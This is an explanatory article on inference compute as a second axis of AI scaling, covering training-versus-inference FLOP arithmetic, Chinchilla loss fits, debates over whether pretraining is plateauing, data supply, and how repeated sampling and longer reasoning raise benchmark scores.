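# Inference compute as a second way to scale AI, and how far it could be pushed

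## Two places to spend compute: training a model and running it

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving a system by giving it more of some resource, usually computation (compute), without changing its basic design. Developers use training compute to make a model and inference compute, which many researchers call test-time compute, to run the finished model on a task. For years they improved language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly by increasing training compute. Since late 2024 they have also increased the compute a model uses on each answer.

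A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has many billions of them. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

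Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters to make it better at predicting text and other data. Reasoning training, a later stage, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming, and receives a reward for correct results. Models trained this way write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

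### Counting the computation

Two approximations carry most of the arithmetic in this subject:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

inference compute ≈ 2 × N FLOP per token

N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used to compute a given token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

The derivation comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, a model with N parameters multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running sum, for a total of 2N operations. Running a model requires only this forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N for each training token and 6ND for a run of D tokens.

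Researchers differ over which parameters to count in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, while the influential 2022 "Chinchilla" study counted all parameters. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), leaving out the embedding parameters biases estimates for small models, but the difference fades for large ones.

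The 2N formula also omits a term that matters more for long answers. The model processes each new token using all the tokens before it, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues analysed, this extra compute, as a fraction of 2N, is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the network). They worked with contexts of 1,024 tokens and could safely drop the term. In a model of width 10,000, however, the extra compute would equal 2N once the context reached 120,000 tokens, so the formula underestimates the compute needed for very long reasoning.

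A hypothetical but plausible model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Generating a 1,000-token answer would take 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, 30 billion times less. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### A cost paid once and a cost paid every time

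A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over every later use of the model. Inference costs grow with use, because each answer needs its own computation.

If a model processes T tokens over its working life, inference takes 2NT operations, which equals the 6ND used in training when T is three times D. The model in the example would reach that point after 30 trillion tokens. That is 30 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 300 million answers if each one takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning.

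Popular models do pass this point. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) observed in *Trading off compute in training and inference* that inference over a model's lifetime often uses far more compute than training did. They also observed that a single inference uses roughly the square root of the training compute, though this varies a good deal. The square root arises because, when developers raise D in proportion to N, training compute grows with the square of N, while the compute per token grows only in proportion to N.

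6ND describes only the compute for the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies first spend compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. This increases the up-front compute, possibly by a lot, but like the final run's compute, it doesn't depend on how many people later use the product.

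Whether to spend on training or inference therefore depends on how much the model will be used. Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that an expensive improvement to the base model can be cheap per query if the model will answer billions of queries, while heavy inference spending can be rational when a few valuable queries dominate. A developer that expects heavy use also has a reason to train a smaller model on more data, because more data raises only the cost of training, while a larger N raises the cost of both training and inference.

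### Raising the budget of one query

A query here is any single task given to a system, from a chat question to a research problem that takes days. Its per-query budget is the inference compute used on it, or the price of that compute. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), published with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, describes the three ways to raise this budget.

The model can think for longer by writing more reasoning tokens before it answers. This is serial scaling, because each step builds on the ones before. The model can also make many separate attempts at the same problem, which is parallel scaling. This requires a way to choose among the results, such as a majority vote or a verifier, which is anything that can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A system with tools can also act over more steps, calling functions, checking the results and continuing. Anthropic called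 this "action scaling" and gave the example of a model playing the video game Pokémon Red through tens of thousands of interactions, far more than fit in its context at once.

When these methods are combined, the increases in compute multiply. If a plain answer takes 500 tokens, reasoning that brings it to 20,000 tokens uses 40 times as much compute, and a hundred such attempts use 4,000 times as much. If a task has fifty steps and each gets the same treatment, the factor is 200,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, OOM for short, is a factor of ten). Software can therefore greatly increase the compute used without any change to the model, though this doesn't guarantee a better result.

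Customers can already partly control how much compute a model uses to answer them. OpenAI's developer documentation lists reasoning-effort settings that range from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and a separate "pro" mode in which the system does more work for one final answer. A response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The user does not see these tokens but pays for them at the output-token rate.

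Unlike pretraining compute, inference compute can be adjusted for each query, so the most compute anyone uses on a single query can change almost independently of the average across all queries. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of using 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on everything else.

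The maximum compute spent on a query can grow far more than the average. If one query in a million gets a million times the usual compute, the maximum rises by six orders of magnitude while the average only doubles. With a fixed stock of chips, a hundredfold increase on every query means that the operator can serve only one per cent as many queries, as Ord also concludes. A claim that inference "can grow a thousandfold" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it concerns the maximum or the average.

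### From game search to o1

Game-playing programs used compute this way well before language models did. A chess or Go program can look ahead through possible moves and replies, and a longer search generally finds a better move. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, combined this kind of search with a neural network. For any position, the network gave a probability for each available move and an estimate of who would win. The search called the network thousands of times and used its outputs to decide which lines to explore.

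AlphaGo Zero also used search during training. As Ord recounts in the Forethought essay, the program played games against itself with search switched on, and training then moved the network's own predictions closer to the combined results of network and search. The improved network made the next round of search stronger. Reasoning training also involves running the model, since it must generate attempts before the procedure can reward them. Generating text therefore counts as training when its purpose is to improve a model, and as inference when its purpose is to serve a query.

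In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training compute and inference compute could replace each other in Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a rhombic board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns entirely by playing itself. Saving each model at several points in its training gave him 2,800 versions. He rated them on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins, and set perfect play at zero.

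In the main experiment, every version searched 64 nodes, or positions, per move. Between random and perfect play, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo points. Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 node to 512. Larger searches made the same network stronger, along an S-shaped curve. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could search about 15 times fewer nodes and keep its strength, down to the minimum of one node.

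Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at test time than in training, so he was surprised that the two kinds of compute could so easily substitute for each other. His explanation was that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

The result is clean but narrow, because the searches spanned less than three OOMs and Hex on a small board has a definite ceiling in perfect play. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the work and found that the rate of exchange is not constant. A little over 1.6 OOMs of inference replaced one OOM of training among weak players, while 1.1 OOMs of inference replaced 1.6 OOMs of training among strong ones. At perfect play, there was no tradeoff left. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength also rises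 steadily with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but this does not show that the tradeoff between training and search extends beyond Hex. For language models, the exchange rate varies with the task and the method.

Language models got their own version of the idea on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported, with a chart for each, that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. It added that the constraints on this approach differ substantially from those on pretraining. *o1* (2024), a reference page on the model, reproduces a statement from the same day by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. He wrote that the first version thought for seconds, but the aim was for later ones to think for hours, days or even weeks. He asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof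 of the Riemann hypothesis.

### What a second axis of scaling would have to mean

People often describe o1 as the start of a second axis of scaling, alongside pretraining. This is a stronger claim than saying that extra inference compute helps, since any method that raises a score by a few points helps. Pretraining sets a demanding standard, because Kaplan and colleagues found smooth trends in a model's prediction error, some of them across more than seven orders of magnitude. The comparison suggests three tests for inference.

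The first is range, meaning that the gains have to continue over many orders of magnitude of inference compute. They can be small at each step, so logarithmic returns, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points, would qualify. A method whose results plateau after thirty attempts would not, nor would one whose gains depend on a researcher redesigning the system at every step, since the progress would then come from the redesign.

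The second test is whether gains from inference add to gains from training. Evidence that one can replace the other is not enough. If heavy use of today's model only matches what the next model will do in a single attempt that uses little compute, inference compute gives early access to a result that training would have delivered anyway. That access may be very valuable, but it does not raise the limit of what AI can eventually do. Inference is an independent way to scale only if the next model also improves when given more inference compute.

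The board game Hex gives a small example of what passing would look like. Villalobos and Atkinson modeled a player's rating as the sum of two S-shaped curves, one in training compute and one in the number of search nodes, so a given increase in search adds as many points to a weak network as to a strong one. They chose that form before fitting it, so the fit alone is weak evidence that the two effects add. But they also found that larger networks alone stalled about 500 Elo points short of perfect play, and that only more search closed the gap.

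Language models may not behave so neatly. Zhao expects inference compute to help base models of intermediate skill most, because weak ones mostly repeat their failures and strong ones have little left to gain on easy questions. On this view, better training would sometimes raise the value of inference compute and sometimes lower it, depending on how hard the task is.

The third test is affordability, meaning whether anyone has the money and chips to run the computation. The result can differ between the maximum budget for a single answer and the average budget across all queries. A laboratory or a government might pay a million times the usual price for one proof or drug candidate, but no operator could do that for every customer's question. The limit on the maximum budget depends on how much the answer is worth and how much computation can usefully go into it before it is due. The limit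 on the average budget depends on the price of a token and the world's supply of hardware, which has to serve all queries at once.

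## Is pretraining reaching its limits?

In late 2024, news outlets began to declare scaling dead because larger pretraining runs were no longer worth their cost. This can mean that more pretraining has stopped improving models at all, that each further gain costs many times more than the last, or that gains continue at the usual rate but a developer with a limited budget gets more from spending it elsewhere, such as on reasoning training.

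If pretraining had stopped working, using more inference compute would be one of the few ways left to improve results. If developers have instead found a cheaper way to improve them for now, they will return to larger pretraining runs when those gains run out, and will then have better models on which to spend inference compute.

### What a larger run buys

Researchers track pretraining through the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. To compute it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, because that would require certainty about every token and text is partly unpredictable.

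The standard formula for how the loss falls comes from the "Chinchilla" study. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. The second term is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. These two terms together make up the reducible loss, the part that more training can remove.

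The exponents determine how much compute it takes to reduce the loss. With α = 0.34, halving the size term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters. With β = 0.28, halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens. Training compute grows with the product of parameters and tokens, so halving the whole reducible loss takes about 91 times as much compute.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. The original constants fit those points poorly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. Under the corrected constants, the same improvement takes less compute.

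| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Growth in N that halves the size term | 7.7× | 7.3× |
| Growth in D that halves the data term | 11.9× | 6.7× |
| Growth in compute that halves the reducible loss | about 91× | about 49× |

On either fit, ten times as much compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, but the total loss falls by a much smaller fraction because most of it is irreducible. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Using 49 times as much compute would lower the total by 4 per cent, to 1.90.

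These figures are less certain at today's scale. Grok 4 used more than 800 times Chinchilla's compute, and most of the models used to fit the formula were far smaller than Chinchilla. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's loss predictions get worse the further a run is from those used to fit it. The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for the same budget, the Chinchilla team's methods recommended 40 billion parameters on one web dataset and 73 billion on another. The advice to increase model size and data together is more reliable because it requires only that α and β be about equal, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes as the key empirical finding.

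### The Scaling Paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord concludes from such numbers that the scaling laws are evidence of poor but predictable scaling. In the trend that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, the loss falls with the 0.05th power of compute, so halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the compute it needs grows with the 20th power of the quality they want. Ord argues that better algorithms do not change this, because they divide the compute needed by a constant factor (about three each year, on the estimate he uses) without changing the exponent.

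The million-fold figure refers to the total loss, including the part that no amount of training can remove. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said it takes a million times the compute to halve the error "that's remaining". A listener could easily take that to mean the reducible loss, but on the Chinchilla fits, halving the reducible loss takes 49 to 91 times the compute. A millionfold increase would cut it to between an eighth and a twelfth of its starting value.

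Ord also argues that the Chinchilla results make matters worse, because their curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. A fixed floor under the loss produces this kind of bend even when the reducible part follows an ordinary power law. But the floor can't be observed directly, and the two fits place it 0.12 apart. That gap is most of Chinchilla's reducible loss on the corrected fit, so the formula is a weak guide to how much improvement remains.

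Ord's other example, the GPT series, is stronger. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 used roughly 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so each took about 70 times as much compute as the one before. The Chinchilla fits imply that halving the reducible loss takes close to the same increase. Each generation was an obvious improvement, but two more steps of this size from GPT-4 would require 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times the largest known run.

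Whether this is worth the money depends on how valuable a halving is, and Ord largely concedes the other side's point on this. Progress per unit of compute can be poor while progress per year is fast, as long as someone keeps paying for more compute. A model's value may also rise much faster than any technical measure of its quality, and a system that could do half of the world's work would justify enormous costs.

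### What small drops in loss have brought

The best data on that question come from OpenAI. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He calls the loss described above log-perplexity. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary text, so the values are not comparable with Chinchilla's.

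GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could use a chain of thought productively, which led to the later reasoning models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, citing the same post, reports that a model that scored about 0.76 began to settle long-standing open problems in mathematics.

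These improvements are small in terms of probability. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of 37 per cent on average (using the geometric mean). A loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40 per cent, and 0.76 to 47 per cent. But small differences compound over a long text. A drop in loss of 0.15 per token multiplies the probability that a model assigns to a whole 1,000-token program by e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵. When steps depend on one another for pages, as in a proof, a slightly weaker predictor has many chances to make a mistake.

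This supports the reply to Ord that loss is a poor measure of ability, but it doesn't show that the next drop in loss will add as much ability. Pachocki himself stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. By the time the models did research mathematics, they also had reasoning training and better tools, so pretraining alone doesn't explain their achievements.

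### The supply of text

The argument that pretraining will end rests mostly on the limited supply of data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made it in a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He argued that compute keeps growing through better chips, better algorithms and larger clusters, but "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel and said that the industry had reached peak data. Sutskever also thought existing data could still take AI further, according to a press report reproduced in Low (2024), though many retellings omit this.

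His argument depends on how much data a larger run needs. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models, with only 1.8 times as many tokens for ten times the compute. The Chinchilla result raised that to about 3.2 times, since it found that parameters and tokens should each grow with the square root of compute. Training on more data improved the models, but it also meant the supply would run out sooner.

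Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI have made the best-known forecasts of when developers will run out of human-written text to train on. In 2022 they expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised this forecast, estimating the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and predicting that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

The Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives a rough check on the later forecast. At that ratio, a model trained once on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. That is about 54 times the compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would reach the limit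 around the end of 2027.

The earlier forecast looks too pessimistic, since the losses of OpenAI's models were still falling in late 2026. It is too early to judge the later one. Outsiders can't check how close any developer has come, because the leading companies don't publish the size of their training sets.

The usable stock of text could also turn out to be smaller or larger than estimated. Owners can withdraw text. Benzinga's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells* reports the Data Provenance Initiative's finding that websites blocked AI companies from a quarter of high-quality data sources between 2023 and 2024. Developers can extend their supply by repeating text or adding text that other models generate. Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. But Hoffmann and colleagues claim that their results carry over between datasets only when a model sees its data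 no more than once, so the formula may not hold when data is repeated many times.

Running out of new text would not stop progress immediately. If D stayed at 300 trillion tokens, the data term in the corrected formula would be about 0.01, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla, and larger models could still reduce the size term. By this estimate, most of the reducible loss would be gone by the time the text ran out. But this is a long extrapolation, and OpenAI's figures suggest that small amounts of remaining loss can matter a great deal.

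### The cost and length of a run

Training runs are expensive but still affordable for the largest companies. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, on 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) for 90 to 120 days. At $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, that comes to $500 million to $1 billion. Infobae does not say who made the estimate. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, expects the next model to need 400,000 GPUs. A run of the same length at the same prices would then cost $2 billion to $4 billion.

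Microsoft alone planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in 2025, so the price of one training run is a looser constraint than electricity and construction, which are harder to secure quickly. According to Infobae, 400,000 GPUs would need about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, enough to use the full capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

Pretraining runs also compete with a company's other uses for its chips. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Such a run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, leaving only the rest for customers and researchers.

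Hardware supply will eventually slow the growth of training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, its share of the available chips doubles every year. A single developer can add computing power faster than the market grows for a while, but a run that already needs half of the developer's chips can double its share only once more.

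Developers can also train for longer on the same chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects slower growth after 2027 if runs stop lengthening. Runs will have to stop lengthening at some point, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If the effective computing power available for a run grows by a factor of g each year, and each run keeps the chips and algorithms it started with, the run that produces the best model by a given date lasts 1/ln(g) years. That is about six months if g is seven.

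GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days, according to the leaked data that Transformer cites, and the figure for Astra is similar. Extending such runs to six months would give a one-time increase in training compute of about a factor of two.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. Many people found it disappointing. You told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought it worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. It also cost 15 times as much as the earlier GPT-4o for input tokens and ten times as much for output tokens, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

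A disappointing product can still follow the scaling trend, since ten times the compute should remove only a third of the reducible loss. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tests this using benchmark scores from Meta's eight Llama 3 text models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models came out within eight months of each other, so improvements in methods had little effect on the approximate relationship between pretraining compute and performance. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the score predicted by extrapolating that relationship from GPT-4.

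The test is evidence against the claim that pretraining had stopped working, but it is lenient because it ignores progress in algorithms. GPT-4.5 was released almost two years after GPT-4. If better algorithms cut the necessary compute threefold each year, as Ord's source estimates, they should have given GPT-4.5 about nine times more effective compute on top of the tenfold increase in compute itself. A model that only matched the compute trend would then have fallen short of what its developers could reasonably expect.

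GPT-5, released in August 2025, seemed to confirm the doubts. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the better return on post-training spending at the time. Most developers had previously spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reasoning methods then made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance.

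In Epoch AI's round-number example, OpenAI could get the same overall result by spending $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, with $2 million going to later training either way. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and varies with the benchmark.

Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 would presumably have produced an even better model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not do this because reasoning training on so large a model would have required more experiments, time and suitable training problems than it had. Competitors were also gaining customers, particularly in coding. So OpenAI pushed the new methods as far as it could on a smaller model and released that.

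On this account, OpenAI prioritised reasoning training over pretraining within a limited budget. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total spending on research compute, including experiments, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The account also holds that developers could increase reasoning training very quickly only because it started so small, and that once it took up a large share of the budget, further growth would cost as much as growth in pretraining. Epoch AI expected this to happen within about a year, and therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

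Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, took a similar view in 2025. He wrote that "Pre-training isn't dead" and that it was on hold until the returns from reasoning slowed to the same logarithmic rate. Rohan Pandey, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that critics were declaring the end of pretraining before companies had finished the data centres for the next large runs.

### Pretraining in 2026

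OpenAI's later figures fit this story of a pause and a return. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the company's chart shows little difference between the pretraining losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 is the exception in that period, with a lower loss that its greater size would explain. Losses fall steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards, through GPT-6.2 Astra to an unreleased model with an even lower loss. Most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must therefore have come from later stages of training, and pretraining began to contribute again in 2026.

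The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI systems automating the work. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company had already credited its September flagship to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Raschka, an independent researcher who had long doubted the talk of a plateau, thinks the chart supports his view that pretraining continued to matter while reasoning training got the attention.

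This is strong evidence against the claim that pretraining has stopped working, but it comes from one company's tests of its own models on private data. OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could have introduced error because an average per token depends on their length. Google and Anthropic have published no comparable series.

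The chart also plots the losses against dates. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training FLOP, which is the graph needed to determine whether returns to scale have continued. If OpenAI reached its new losses mainly through better algorithms and data, pretraining has improved, but that doesn't show that scaling up still helps. If it used 50 times more compute, the old formula may still hold.

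No developer or research institute appears to have published a compute estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run. The reported hardware for Astra allows only a rough guess at its training compute. If each of 100,000 GPUs sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, a plausible rate for recent Nvidia chips, then 90 to 120 days of training would take 0.8 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be up to twice Grok 4's total and probably more than GPT-4.5's, as Epoch AI predicted. We can't tell from this estimate how OpenAI divided the compute between pretraining and reasoning training.

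## How extra attempts and longer reasoning raise the score

A language model can give a different answer each time it gets the same question, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can already produce the solution, and using more inference compute to run more attempts makes a correct answer more likely to appear. How well this works depends on how often the model answers correctly and whether there is a way to recognise the correct answers.

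### The main methods

Repeated sampling is the simplest form of parallel scaling. The model answers the same question many times independently, and a vote or a verifier then selects the final answer.

Majority voting takes the most common final answer from several attempts. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60 per cent of the time, a vote among 11 attempts is right 75 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 attempts is right 98 per cent of the time. But if the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 25 per cent with 11 attempts and 2 per cent with 101. As the number of attempts grows, the score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

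Best-of-n sampling generates n complete answers, scores each with a verifier, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The verifier may be a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly) or a reward model (a second model that predicts whether an answer is correct). Unlike a vote, a good verifier can pick out one right answer among many wrong ones.

Tree search scores unfinished answers as well. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of beam search in which the language model might write 16 possible first steps. A process reward model estimates how likely each one is to lead to a correct answer, and the software keeps the best four. The language model then writes four continuations of each, making 16 again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. In lookahead search, the model writes a few steps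 past each candidate before the candidate is scored, which should make the score more accurate but takes more compute.

In revision, the model reads its earlier answers and writes a new one. Simply asking models to correct themselves rarely helped on reasoning problems, so Snell and colleagues trained a model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Its accuracy kept improving beyond four revisions. However, it turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones, because the earlier attempts in its training data were all wrong. A vote or a verifier therefore still had to choose among the revisions.

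A long chain of thought can do much of this inside a single response. The model tries an approach, checks the result, backtracks and reports one answer, so the user doesn't need a separate rule for choosing. But one long chain is slower than many short attempts run in parallel. A hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens contain as many tokens as one chain of a million, but can finish about a hundred times sooner.

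### Why the returns are logarithmic

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, is 1 per cent, then 10 attempts give a 10 per cent chance of solving it at least once, 69 give 50 per cent, 100 give 63 per cent and 300 give 95 per cent. For any small p, raising that chance from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 22 times as many attempts.

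A benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty, and this spreads the gains over a much wider range. Suppose the success rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10,000 to 1. A quarter of the problems then lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, another quarter between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and so on. Since k attempts solve most problems with a success rate well above 1/k and few with a rate well below it, each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly one more quarter within reach. Averaging the formula over all the problems gives these figures:

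| Attempts per problem | Coverage | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | |
| 10 | 31.8% | 20.9 points |
| 100 | 56.2% | 24.4 points |
| 1,000 | 80.2% | 24.0 points |
| 10,000 | 97.6% | 17.4 points |
| 100,000 | 100.0% | 2.4 points |

In the middle of the range, returns are logarithmic, at about 25 points for each tenfold increase. The slope depends on how widely the problems vary in difficulty, so a straight line on such a graph reflects the benchmark as much as the method. If the success rates covered only two orders of magnitude, a tenfold increase would add up to 50 points, and if they covered eight, it would add about 12.

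Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this account on 128 mathematics problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula implies. Across the whole set it fell much more slowly, as a power law, with the negative logarithm of coverage proportional to k^−b. They proved that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), meaning that the benchmark has enough very hard problems. Once coverage is high, its negative logarithm almost equals the unsolved share, so with b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve the number of unsolved problems.

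This also lets researchers forecast the gains by estimating the distribution of single-attempt success rates from a modest number of attempts, then calculating the rest of the curve. In tests on synthetic data, this method was as accurate as the usual curve fitting and used 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute. The forecast still depends on an assumption about the hardest problems, because a problem that a model fails 10,000 times may have a success rate of 1 in 20,000 or of zero.

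### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

The data came from *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). They gave two of Meta's Llama 3 models 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets: school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH) and competitive programming (CodeContests). They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each problem in a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software issues from GitHub.

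Coverage rose smoothly on all five benchmarks. DeepSeek's model solved 15.9 per cent of the software issues with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time, built on stronger models, solved 43 per cent. Some very weak models improved even more. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27 to 57 per cent on MATH. But repeated sampling helps only when a model already has some chance of success. None of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen little code in training.

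For most models and tasks, coverage c approximately followed the formula c = exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative constants fitted to each case. The formula fit less exactly than the scaling laws for training do, and it sometimes fit poorly on the formal proofs.

Models from the same family had similarly shaped curves when score was plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, with the better models' curves further to the left. A better model needed fewer attempts to reach a given score, but raising the score from there by a given amount took roughly the same multiple of attempts for every model. This is early evidence that gains from inference can add to gains from training, at least until the model has solved nearly everything on the benchmark.

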